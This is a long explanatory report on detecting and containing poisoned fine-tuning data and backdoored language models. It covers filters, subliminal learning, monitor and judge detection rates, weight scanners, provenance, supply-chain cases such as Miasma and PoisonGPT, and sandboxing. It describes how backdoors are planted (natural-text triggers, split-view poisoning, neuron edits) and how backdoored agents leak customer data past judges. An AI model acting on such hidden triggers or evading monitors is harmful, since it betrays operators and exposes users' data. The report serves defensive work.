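Anomaly detection flags records that are unlike the rest of the file. Software typically converts each record to a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, then measures the distance from each record to its nearest neighbours. The software can also flag a sudden run of messages from one sender, or a phrase that nearly always occurs with the same category.

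Screening uploaded data could catch a scrambled batch, text from the wrong dataset or a strange string that recurs in fifty emails. It should also check for triggers made of ordinary text. With 5 per cent of the web data poisoned, Boisvert and colleagues found that such a trigger worked 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for a random-looking one of the same length.

Rarity is also a poor sign of malice. A tenant's email in Welsh, or the only email to report a smell of gas, will look like an outlier. If the association automatically deletes outliers, its model will be worst at handling unusual cases, so it makes more sense for a person to review the outliers. If the filter flags 2 per cent of 5,000 emails, somebody has to read 100. None of the experiments described here measured how well this kind of filtering finds poisoned fine-tuning data.

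### Harm that no single example contains

A content classifier gives each example a score and rejects those above a threshold. Training adds up the effects of all the examples. For small steps, the total change in the weights is roughly

Δθ ≈ −η × Σ gᵢ

Here η is the step size and gᵢ is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on example i fastest. Suppose, in invented units, that each of 5,000 examples moves the weights 0.001 units in the same direction, which weakens refusals. A rule that rejects any example that moves the weights more than 0.01 units would accept them all, but together they move the weights 5 units.

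Screening uploaded data for harmful content cannot prevent the accidental loss of safety training that harmless data can cause. The database queries that raised GPT-4.1's rate of harmful answers to 12.4 per cent were harmless, so even a perfect content classifier should have accepted every one.

The effect of training data also depends on its context. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, but training on insecure code written for teaching does not, so Egler and colleagues included a set of it among their harmless examples. A classifier that flagged security holes would reject both kinds of code.

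### Subliminal learning

A harder case is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes took on the trait. Asked about its favourite animal, it could reply with a pun about purring as well as the word "cat".

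Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service. They also found it in Qwen2.5 7B, and another team found it in Gemma 3 4B. Traits more serious than a preference for cats can be transferred this way. Egler and colleagues' set of harmful models includes one fine-tuned on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, and a reviewer who read every line of such a file would see only numbers.

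The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A short calculation suggests why. Let the student start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher be the same model after a small change δ, so that its weights are θ₀ + δ. On any given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each output number responds to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. To find how far this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by δ:

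δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, whatever the input. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's other behaviours, or at worst does not move it away from them. The guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from unrelated weights, because δ then doesn't describe the gap between the two models.

The calculation covers one small training step and a teacher whose weights have changed. It does not directly apply to a teacher that was only given an instruction about cats, and it does not predict how strong the trait will be. The cause of the effect is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The paper's experiments use models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models.

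Egler and colleagues consider subliminal learning a less likely method of attack on fine-tuning services, since the attacker may need a misaligned teacher with the same architecture as the student. But it could happen by accident, because customers often train one model on another's answers. OpenAI suggests collecting good answers from GPT-4.1 to fine-tune the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. If the teacher has an unwanted behavior, screening its answers may not prevent the student from learning it.

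### Training loss

The loss can indicate problems during training. OpenAI's service saves a checkpoint after each pass through the file, keeps the last three, and can report the loss on examples held out of training. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the model is memorising its examples, and an earlier checkpoint may work better. A loss that barely falls suggests scrambled labels or a badly chosen step size.

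A small number of poisoned examples hardly affects the average training loss. If 9,950 clean emails have a loss of 1 each and 50 poisoned ones have a loss of 3, the average is 1.01. Checking each example's loss separately would make the 50 easier to spot early in training, but their loss falls as the model learns them. Pallakonda and colleagues' four models had almost identical final losses but very different backdoors.

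Held-out data taken from the same file, as OpenAI recommends, do not solve this problem. A random tenth of a poisoned file will contain about a tenth of the poison, so a low held-out loss means the model has learned the file's patterns, including any bad ones. The association would do better to hold out a few hundred emails that its own staff have checked. A false alarm at this stage usually leads to another training run or leaves the customer with a model that stopped learning too soon.

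### Safety tests on the finished model

A test of the finished model can catch harm that the provider could not see in the data. After training, Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the custom model and scores its answers for the same four kinds of harm. If too many answers are harmful, the customer cannot deploy the model and does not pay for the training. Microsoft also requires this evaluation before a customer can use a checkpoint from a paused job. Microsoft does not state what rate of harmful answers it accepts.

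A test with too few questions can miss harmful behaviour. If a model gives harmful answers to 12.4 per cent of requests, a test with 330 requests should produce about 41 of them, while a test with 20 has a 7 per cent chance of producing none. Smaller changes are harder to detect. A rise from 1.5 to 3.3 per cent, like the one Llama-2 showed after training on maths problems, would increase the expected number of harmful answers in 330 from about 5 to about 11. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that evaluations become less consistent after fine-tuning, which is a reason to run them more than once.

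OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company tests all fine-tuned models, and OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations, suited to their use. Customers need these because a general safety test will not reveal that a model favours one plumber or marks urgent repairs as routine.

A false alarm at this stage wastes the time the customer has already waited for training. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer said that their model, which turned requests for data analysis into plans, had begun to fail OpenAI's tests. A dataset that had passed before now failed too, even with the same training settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. If the account is right, the dataset failed because the test had changed.

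### An auditor that compares the models

Egler and colleagues combined several of these checks. They gave an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, access to the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The agent chose how to investigate and rated the risk from 0 to 10. It audited eight harmful models and five harmless ones, 20 times each, with different sets of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Harmful models caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
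|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models only | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training file only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The file, both models and a test it could adapt to the file | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole file | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The training file was the most useful single source because reading it gave ideas for what to ask the models. Subliminal learning was much harder to recognise from the file alone.

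The best figure, 56.2 per cent, is less reliable than it looks because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate therefore allows only one false alarm, and a single high score in an audit of a harmless model can greatly change the detection rate. For example, the auditor with every tool except code caught 4.2 per cent at that rate but nearly 60 per cent when the team allowed five false alarms.

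Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would create a lot of work for a large provider. If 20 of 10,000 training jobs were malicious, the auditor would flag about 11 of them along with 100 harmless ones. Some of those 100 might still deserve attention, because Egler and colleagues attribute part of their false-alarm rate to harmless data that had weakened a model's safety training.

### Clean results and unknown triggers

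A test can reveal a backdoor only if something in the test sets it off. The value of a clean result is easiest to see as a change in the odds that a backdoor exists:

odds after the test = odds before × P(clean result | backdoor) / P(clean result | no backdoor)

If the test does not contain the trigger and the backdoor never appears without it, a clean result is equally likely with or without a backdoor. The result therefore does not change the odds that the model has a backdoor, however many questions the test contains. In practice, some backdoors also affect answers to prompts without the trigger, so a clean result is slight evidence that the model has no backdoor, though this evidence is weakest for the best-hidden ones.

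Testers cannot feasibly try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, which would take nearly 4,000 years to test at a thousand per second. Li and colleagues point out that a trigger need not be a phrase. Researchers have used long text templates, conversation topics and cues that carry over between languages. The tester would also need to recognise the bad behaviour, which may look ordinary.

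A backdoored model can even score higher on tests of usefulness. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned a shop agent on the data from the tampered tools, the share of tasks it completed rose from 22.6 to 43.8 per cent, and the backdoor worked every time.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that uses three signals to search a model for likely backdoor triggers, without requiring information about what the backdoor does.

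The first is a change in the model's internal calculation when the trigger is present. The trigger's tokens draw attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt, in a pattern that the researchers call a double triangle. The output also becomes much less varied. Entropy measures this variety:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, where p is the probability of each. If a hundred tokens are equally probable, H is about 4.6. If one of them has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest, H is about 0.1. A backdoor that makes the model always produce the same sentence causes this kind of drop in H.

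The second signal is memorisation. When the researchers prompted backdoored models with markers from their chat format, the models often reproduced pieces of their poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger. They reproduced clean training data less often.

The third is that backdoors respond to approximate triggers. Part of the trigger phrase often works, and in some models a single token is enough, which makes the search much shorter. If any one word of a three-word trigger were enough, trying all 50,000 words at a thousand per second would take less than a minute.

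The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model, then picks out suspicious fragments, scores them on the three signals and returns a ranked list. It needs to run the model but not train it. Microsoft tested it on clean and deliberately backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including some trained with LoRA. Microsoft calls the scanner effective and its false-positive rate low, but its announcement gives no figure for either, so an operator cannot tell from it how reliable a clean result is.

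The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. Microsoft says the scanner has more difficulty with varied outputs, such as insecure code, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It also requires access to the model's weights, so the housing association could scan an open model it had fine-tuned itself, but would have to rely on the provider to run the scan if it used a fine-tuning service.

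Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, another method that needs access to the weights, on models that already had a backdoor before fine-tuning on clean data. The method compares the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, finds the main directions of change, and flags any task that activates them unusually strongly. It flagged every backdoored task, but it was useless as a detector because it also flagged 97 per cent of harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks.

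The researchers blame the data used to define "normal". For customer service, this data consisted largely of general examples of tool use, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. Better reference data might improve the method, but an operator who has just downloaded someone else's model may not have any.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring has one advantage over every earlier check because a backdoor needs a trigger, and the provider can see the conversation in which the attacker or someone else supplies it. Microsoft applies content filters by default to the language models that customers run through Azure OpenAI. OpenAI may block end users whose requests suggest dangerous work in biology or chemistry, and an organisation that repeatedly breaks its rules can lose access altogether. A mistaken block can do far more harm than wrongly rejecting a file, since it may interrupt a service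 that people depend on.

Content filters on live traffic miss the same things as content filters on data. Boisvert and colleagues tried a broader approach, using one of three GPT-5 models to judge whether each of the agent's actions was legitimate.

| Judge | Web: malicious actions caught | Web: false alarms | Customer service: malicious actions caught | Customer service: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
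| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

As a judge, GPT-5 mini was perfect on the web tasks but did more harm than good in customer service, and the largest model did not do best in either setting. Boisvert and colleagues explain that the malicious action was an ordinary tool call, wrong only in light of what the customer had asked for. Customer-service agents regularly handle names, addresses and card numbers, so a judge has less evidence to distinguish a leak from routine work.

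Running a second model to judge every action is also expensive. A judge that approves each action before the agent carries it out can prevent a leak, but it slows the service. A judge that only reviews the logs afterwards may detect a leak after the customer's data has already reached the attacker's server.

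## Tracking where data came from and vetting its suppliers

Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what people have done to it since. It can show that fifty of the housing association's 5,000 emails came from one new account on a single night, or that somebody changed the categories after the file left the clerk and before it was uploaded. Filters and tests cannot show this, because they examine only what is in a file or how a model behaves.

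Tools for tracking provenance can support the claim that a file came from a particular supplier or that nobody has changed it since, but they cannot establish that the file is safe to train on. Discussions of provenance often conflate these three claims. A supplier's genuine, unaltered file may contain examples that a resentful annotator poisoned, while a file of unknown origin may be harmless.

### Hashes and signatures

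The hashes used to find duplicate records can also show whether anyone has changed a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one "urgent" to "routine" anywhere in the 5,000 emails produces a completely different hash. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one.

The association can compute the hash when a manager approves the training file, store it, and compute it again just before training. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the file since the approval. A file that was already poisoned when the manager approved it will still pass. Someone who can replace both the file and the stored hash can also avoid a mismatch, so the association should store the hash where the people who edit the file cannot change it.

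A digital signature adds evidence of origin. The supplier holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. It computes the file's hash and signs that, and the customer checks the result:

s = Sign(private key, H(file))

Verify(public key, H(received file), s) = true or false

Here H is the hash function and s is the signature. A true result shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. To conclude that the supplier signed it, the customer also needs to know that the public key belongs to the supplier, which an independent certificate authority can confirm, and that nobody has stolen the private key.

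If everyone who changes a training file signs their own changes, the signatures will usually show whether a customer's management approved forbidden examples or one employee secretly added them. Nobody can tell this from the model's weights.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. Two widely used software formats, OWASP's CycloneDX and the Linux Foundation's SPDX, now also cover AI. CycloneDX calls its machine-learning version an ML-BOM, and SPDX added profiles for AI models and for datasets in version 3.0. A bill for the association's repair-sorting model would list the base model and its version, the training file, any adapter and the training software, with a supplier, licence and hash for each. It would also record which dataset each model was trained on.

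A customer using a bill of materials first checks its signature, then recomputes the hash of each component it has received and compares it with the entry in the bill. After that, the bill mainly helps when something goes wrong elsewhere. If a developer announces that one version of its base model contains a backdoor, an organisation with thirty custom models can search their bills and find out within hours which models are affected.

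The supplier writes the bill of materials itself, and if it leaves out a dataset, nothing in the document reveals the omission. A customer also cannot check the hash of data that the supplier withholds, and developers rarely share a base model's training data.

| Tool | Did the file come from X? | Has anyone changed it? | Is it safe to train on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No evidence | Not since somebody recorded the hash, if it matches | No evidence |
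| Signature | Yes, if the key is X's and nobody has stolen it | Not since X signed it | No evidence |
| Bill of materials | X's own statement, stronger with a signature | Only for components whose hashes the customer can check | No evidence, but it helps to find a component that later proves bad |

### A record for one tenant's email

For data from users, the useful unit is often a single example. The association might keep a record like this one, whose details are invented:

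| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Example | Number 4117, with a hash of the email and its category |
| Account | Tenant account T-2093, opened March 2021 |
| Time | Received 14 September 2026, 08:12 |
| Route | Repairs inbox, then the monthly export |
| Permission | Privacy notice version 3, which allows training for repair sorting only |
| Category | "Urgent", chosen by clerk C-07 |
| Changes | Clerk C-02 removed a name and telephone number on 2 October |
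| Filters passed | Duplicate check, version 2; content filter, version 5 |
| Dataset version | First included in October 2026 |

Each field helps the association trace a problem quickly. If account T-2093 turns out to belong to a fraudster, the association can find everything that came from it. If clerk C-07 has been marking gas leaks as routine, the association can use the category field to find all of that clerk's work, which a record of senders alone would miss. If version 5 of the filter turns out to have had a fault, the association can use the version number to find and recheck what it let through. The dataset version identifies the models that were trained on the example.

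A dishonest insider might edit the records too. One protection is to chain them, so that each entry's hash includes the hash of the entry before it:

eₙ = H(recordₙ, eₙ₋₁)

Changing record 4117 changes e₄₁₁₇ and every later value. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all of these values, so the association should regularly give the latest one to an outsider, such as its auditor.

These records are most useful after something has gone wrong. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which traces a piece of insecure code back to the training examples that taught a model to write it. The software summarises the unsafe behaviour, narrows the training files to 500 candidates, and has a language model judge each one. In a pool of more than a million Python files, it missed fewer than 3 per cent of the planted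 examples. Each case cost about a third of a dollar and took 47 seconds. Removing the files it found brought the attack's success rate close to zero. However, the three coding flaws in the test are also common in non-malicious code, so the low false-positive rate means little unless the clean files contained many of the same flaws. Once CodeTracer has found a bad example, a provenance record can identify the account or supplier it came from.

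The record is also personal data about a tenant, and a log that nobody may alter makes it hard to honor a tenant's request for deletion. A reasonable compromise is to keep only numbers and hashes in the permanent log and to store the names and emails themselves separately, where staff can delete them.

### What the security agencies advise

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is the most authoritative guidance on this subject. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the American agencies CISA and the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA addressed it chiefly to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure in its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), but most of the advice also suits a housing association.

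The agencies recommend a cryptographically signed provenance database that accepts new entries but never overwrites old ones, so that no single party can alter the data undetected. They want the original dataset signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it. They explicitly include data for fine-tuning and RLHF. When somebody permanently alters an item, even by cropping an image, the new version should be added as a separate entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the NSA advises abandoning the run and auditing the whole database.

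The agencies want operators to verify and validate again whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and to protect that feedback to the same standard as any other training data. A provider that guards its purchased datasets closely but uses thumbs-up clicks for preference tuning without checking them is not following this advice.

Two other parts of the guidance now look weaker. The agencies suggest adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" it. They limit this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference in exactly those cases. The agencies also say that abrupt, dramatic changes in a system's performance suggest an attack, while slow ones suggest that the world no longer matches the training data. That may hold for sabotage, but a backdoor need not change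 measured performance at all.

### Datasets that change after someone has checked them

Some large public datasets are only lists of links to images or pages. The curator checks the linked content and publishes the list. A developer who downloads the content a year later gets whatever is at those addresses by then.

Some of the web domains will have expired in the meantime, and anyone can buy them and put new content at the old addresses. The agencies call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the developer see different content under the same link. Drawing on investigations from 2023, they estimate that about $1,000 often buys control of enough of a dataset to poison it effectively. For COYO-700M, a dataset of captioned images, $60 could be enough.

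Hashes let a developer detect content that was switched after the curator checked it. The curator records a hash of each item during the check, and the developer computes the hash again after downloading and discards any item that does not match. Harmless edits, such as compressing a photograph or updating the date on a page, also change the hash, so an old list may lose a good deal of harmless material. The NSA guidance recommends that curators periodically download the data again and remove or review anything that has changed.

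The hash doesn't help if the data was poisoned before the curator computed it. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of its pages twice a month, at known times, and somebody can make a malicious edit just before the snapshot, too late for volunteers to notice and reverse it. The snapshot's hash then covers the malicious edit too. According to the agencies, an attacker could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. They suggest taking pages in a random order, or holding edits back long enough for somebody to review them. Both force the attacker to keep the bad text in place for longer.

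Data scraped from the open web has no verified original to compare it with. The agencies suggest accepting a scraped fact or caption only if it appears on many separate sites, and they advise organisations that lack the resources for such checks to avoid scraped data.

A customer preparing a small fine-tuning file can avoid this problem more easily by saving the web text, having someone read it, and training on the saved copy. The association could do this with the repair standards on the council's website.

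### Malicious software with valid papers

Software developers have taken provenance further than anyone else in computing, so others can learn from their failures. The system that builds a piece of software can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about the source code and steps that went into it. npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, began to support attestations in 2023. These follow a specification called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), and GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compares them to the ownership history of a painting.

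On 1 June 2026, the security company Wiz found malware called Miasma in packages from the business software company Red Hat. According to Wiz's *Miasma* (2026), the attacker took over a Red Hat employee's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its source code, and added code outside the projects' normal history to avoid code review. The added code included instructions for Red Hat's automated build system, which obtained permission to publish and released the packages to the npm package registry. The packages carried valid SLSA attestations, which are signed records of how software was built. Together they averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, and the malware in them stole passwords and access keys from developers' machines.

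Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions of 32 packages and also describes their provenance signatures as authentic, because they came through Red Hat's legitimate publishing process. Miasma also used stolen credentials to republish other people's packages, but Microsoft calls the attestations on those packages "forged". Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms the 32 packages and traces the stolen account to a malicious code editor extension, but does not discuss the attestations.

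The attestations on the Red Hat packages were true. Red Hat's system had built the packages, and nobody had altered them afterwards. But this did not establish that the packages were safe to install. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns users that established provenance does not guarantee that a package contains no malicious code.

The attestations could still have helped customers reject the packages. They are meant to link a package to the exact version of its source code, and in this case that code was on an oddly named side branch that no reviewer had approved. A customer that accepted only builds from the reviewed main branch would probably have rejected the packages, while one that accepted anything with a valid attestation would have installed them. Red Hat's own web console escaped because the company released no new version of it during the compromise, and because its publishing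 process strips out the kind of installation script the malware needed.

The same thing could happen to a training file. If someone takes over the account of the clerk who signs the association's data, any poisoned records they add will carry the clerk's valid signature. Requiring a second staff member to sign each batch would help, provided that person reads some of the records first.

Official releases can also contain malware. On 17 November 2026, two malicious releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents appeared on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). The toolkit kept working while the added code collected credentials. A team that always installed the newest official release would have received the malware, but one that had fixed its system to version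 1.26.0, the last clean release, and checked its hash would have avoided it.

### What to ask a supplier

No document can prove that data are safe, so a customer has to judge the organisation that supplies them. Vetting a supplier means deciding, before any training, whether and how much to trust it. The questions to ask depend on what it supplies.

| What the supplier provides | Ask | Put in the contract | Inspect |
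|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Where did each part originate, and who could edit it? | Signed deliveries, a record of origin for every item | A random sample, and the hashes of anything it collected from links |
| Labels | Who does the work, and do they use a language model? | An identifier for each annotator, approval of subcontractors | A sample from every annotator |
| Base model | Who trained it, on what, and from which earlier model? | Notice of any known compromise, a hash for every version | The weights against the declared original, and behaviour in the customer's own tests |
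| Adapter | Which exact base model does it fit, and what data trained it? | The training file, or at least its provenance record | The base model's answers with and without the adapter |

The question about language models matters because annotators under time pressure may let a chatbot write their answers, which lowers quality. This could also expose the customer's model to subliminal learning if it shares a base model with the chatbot. A supplier that knows which model its annotators used can at least help the customer avoid training a closely related model.

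The NSA guidance tells customers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier that has never searched its data can sign it honestly. Elsewhere, the agencies go further and suggest that providers describe their filtering methods and supply evidence that the methods work, such as test results. A contract should ask for this description and evidence, because a customer can check them and compare them with what other suppliers offer.

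A contract should also specify how soon the supplier must tell its customers about a break-in, who pays for retraining, and how quickly the supplier must cancel stolen credentials. *AI Security Incident Case*, from the security vendor NSFOCUS, describes a later wave of Miasma in which attackers altered a Microsoft project on 5 June 2026 through an account they had already used to attack a related package on 19 May. Either nobody had replaced the account's access token in those 17 days or the malware had stolen the new one as well.

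Labelling companies deserve particular attention because their workers write directly into the data and customers seldom meet them. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest, had kept working documents for clients including Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anybody with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The open links were a failure of confidentiality, but edit access also threatened the integrity of the data, because somebody who changes the instructions for a labelling project can change thousands of labels without editing them directly. Business Insider did not report that anyone had done so. A customer could have found the weakness by asking who could edit the instructions and testing the answer from a computer outside the company.

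### How many records to check

After delivery, the customer can have its own staff read a sample. Suppose a fraction f of the records are poisoned and reviewers check n of them, chosen at random. Each record is clean with probability 1 − f, so all n are clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one poisoned record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1 per cent of the records are poisoned, 500 checks have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,000 checks, or 25 hours of reading at thirty seconds a record. The formula assumes that the file is much larger than the sample. In the association's file of 5,000 emails, 0.1 per cent is five emails, and about 2,250 checks, nearly half the file, would be enough for 95 per cent.

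Rearranging the formula gives the share of poisoned records that a clean sample could miss. If 500 random records are all clean, the customer can be 95 per cent confident only that less than about 0.6 per cent of the file is poisoned. In a file of 100,000 records, almost 600 could still be poisoned, and the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo needed fewer than 100.

All these figures also assume that reviewers recognise poison on sight. If they recognise a poisoned record only with probability r, the formula becomes

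P = 1 − (1 − rf)ⁿ

If reviewers recognise only one bad record in five (r = 0.2), the 500 checks have less than a 10 per cent chance of success, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 15,000. For genuine letters in praise of a particular plumber, r may be close to zero. For the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments it is effectively zero, so no sample size is large enough. A customer can estimate r by mixing fifty bad records into the sample without telling the reviewers. If they find ten, r is about 0.2, at least for poison that resembles the planted records.

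Sampling works better in combination with provenance. Suppose forty annotators each labelled 2,500 records in a file of 100,000, and one of them poisoned 100. Checking 75 records from every annotator, 3,000 in all, gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one poisoned record, about the same as a plain random sample of that size. But once reviewers find one, they can use the annotator's identifier to locate the 2,500 records that need a full reading. Without the identifier, they would have to search the 97,000 records they had not sampled.

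The customer should draw the inspection sample itself, after delivery. A supplier that chooses the records, or knows in advance which ones the customer will read, can make sure those are good.

### Base models and adapters

A customer that downloads a base model inherits any changes its supplier made to the weights. PoisonGPT is the classic demonstration. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The company then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The edited model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 of a percentage point, so performance tests would not have revealed the edit. However, the upload would have lacked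 a signature from the real EleutherAI, and the hash of its weights would not have matched the original's.

Popularity is a poor substitute for such checks. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer documented a Hugging Face repository that reached first place among trending models in May 2026 while distributing information-stealing malware. The malware was in the files around the model, not in its weights, but a customer who chose the model for its ranking would still have been exposed to it.

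In November 2026, Microsoft security staff published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. The same week, Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reported on Lazarus, a method that needs no training data. The researchers altered fewer than ten neurons (small units of the model) that had been almost inactive, so that the model produced an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the method, which requires the ability to change the model's stored weights.

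The defence against Lazarus depends on provenance. Microsoft advises customers to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. A simple version of the comparison measures, for each group of weights i, how far it has moved relative to its original size:

dᵢ = |wᵢ − wᵢ⁰| / |wᵢ⁰|

Here wᵢ⁰ is a group of weights in the declared base model and wᵢ is the same group in the supplied one. Legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while an implant changes a few groups by a large amount. In an invented example, fine-tuning might change 100,000 groups by about 1 per cent each, and an implant might change eight groups by 300 per cent. Those eight would raise the average change only from 1 per cent to about 1.02 per cent, so the customer should look at the largest values rather than the average.

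A customer can make this comparison only if the supplier has named the base model truthfully and the original is available. The comparison will not reveal a backdoor that the declared base already contains. It may also miss backdoors that come from poisoned training examples, because ordinary training produces these too and may spread them across the weights, as it does with anything else the model learns.

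Microsoft also suggests having advanced AI agents examine the weights for anomalies. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs, and that finding experimental changes is easier than catching an attacker who has designed changes to evade the scanner. His objection is fair. Comparing the weights with the original has a sounder basis because an exact copy should show no differences, but someone still has to decide which differences in a fine-tuned model are suspicious.

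### Why users are different

A company with four data suppliers can spend a day vetting each, but spending one minute on each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would take about 950 years. Users also have less to lose than suppliers, which risk their contracts, reputations, money and future business if they provide poisoned data. A user who submits poisoned ratings risks losing a free account and can open another.

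The association knows its tenants' names and addresses, which is more than most chatbot providers know about their users, but it cannot select only trustworthy tenants because it has to accept repair requests from everybody. Training only on emails from tenants it trusts would produce a model that handles some tenants' problems better than others'. Knowing who supplied the data is also weak evidence that it is safe to train on. A tenant of twenty years can have their email account stolen, and the users whose ratings probably helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic were mostly sincere.

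An operator has to treat every user's contribution as untrusted, however reputable the user. It can limit how much each account contributes and record which account supplied each example, so that it can find and remove an account's examples later. Account age can help reviewers decide which contributions to read first, though an attacker can create an account long before using it.

Customers of a fine-tuning service fall between users and suppliers. The provider can verify a business's identity, take its payment details and hold it to a contract, so it can vet the association, but it still knows nothing about the tenants who wrote the file. The provider could require the association to keep provenance records and produce them after an incident, but unless it asks to see some of those records beforehand, it has to trust the association that they exist.

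## Sandboxing training data, jobs and custom models

An operator that cannot vet its users can still limit how far the harm from a bad contribution spreads by sandboxing, which means confining untrusted data, code or models within a set boundary. Security teams use the word for three measures that an operator can adopt independently: quarantining data before training, isolating the training job, and confining the finished model.

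| Arrangement | Harm it contains | Harm it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine: unverified data stay out of the training set until somebody approves them | Bad records that a check or a reviewer recognises | Bad records that pass every check |
| Job isolation: training runs without access to other customers' data, the open internet or long-lasting credentials | Theft of data and credentials, and damage to other customers' jobs | Poison in the training file, and tampering by software inside the job |
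| Model confinement: only one customer or a small trial group can use the model, and it has few permissions | Harm to other customers, and actions the model has no permission to take | Bad answers to the people who do use the model |

### Quarantine

OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends separate areas with restricted access for data from outside suppliers, data collected while a system is in use, and data ready for training. For the housing association, tenants' emails could arrive in a store that the training software cannot read. The filters run there, staff look at what they flag, and a manager moves approved emails to a second store. The training job can read the second store but not change it, and the clerks who handle incoming emails cannot write to it.

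This arrangement guards against carelessness as well as malice. Without it, a new batch of emails may enter the next training run simply because nobody objected.

Quarantine can also make a weak filter more useful. Suppose a filter recognises only 5 per cent of an attacker's emails, and the attacker sends 60 from one account. If the association deletes just the emails that the filter flags, about 57 remain. If it holds back the whole account as soon as the filter flags one email, its chance of stopping all 60 is

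1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

This assumes that the filter's misses are independent, which is optimistic when the emails resemble one another. If the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean emails, the rule will also hold back about 45 per cent of honest accounts with 60 emails each, so somebody has to review those accounts. An attacker can avoid the rule entirely by sending one email from each of 60 accounts.

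Keeping data in quarantine does not by itself reveal poison that no check recognises. For example, the number lists from the subliminal learning experiments would still look harmless after a month.

### Isolating the training job

A training job is a program, and a malicious or faulty one can damage anything its permissions allow it to reach. Customers of a fine-tuning service may supply part of that program. Google's reinforcement fine-tuning, for example, accepts a scoring rule written in Python, so the service must run code from people it may know little about. The security company Wiz has argued that letting users run AI models is equivalent to letting them run any code they like. According to SC Media, Wiz found that SAP's AI service did not properly separate its customers, after finding similar flaws at Hugging Face and Replicate. SAP has since fixed its service.

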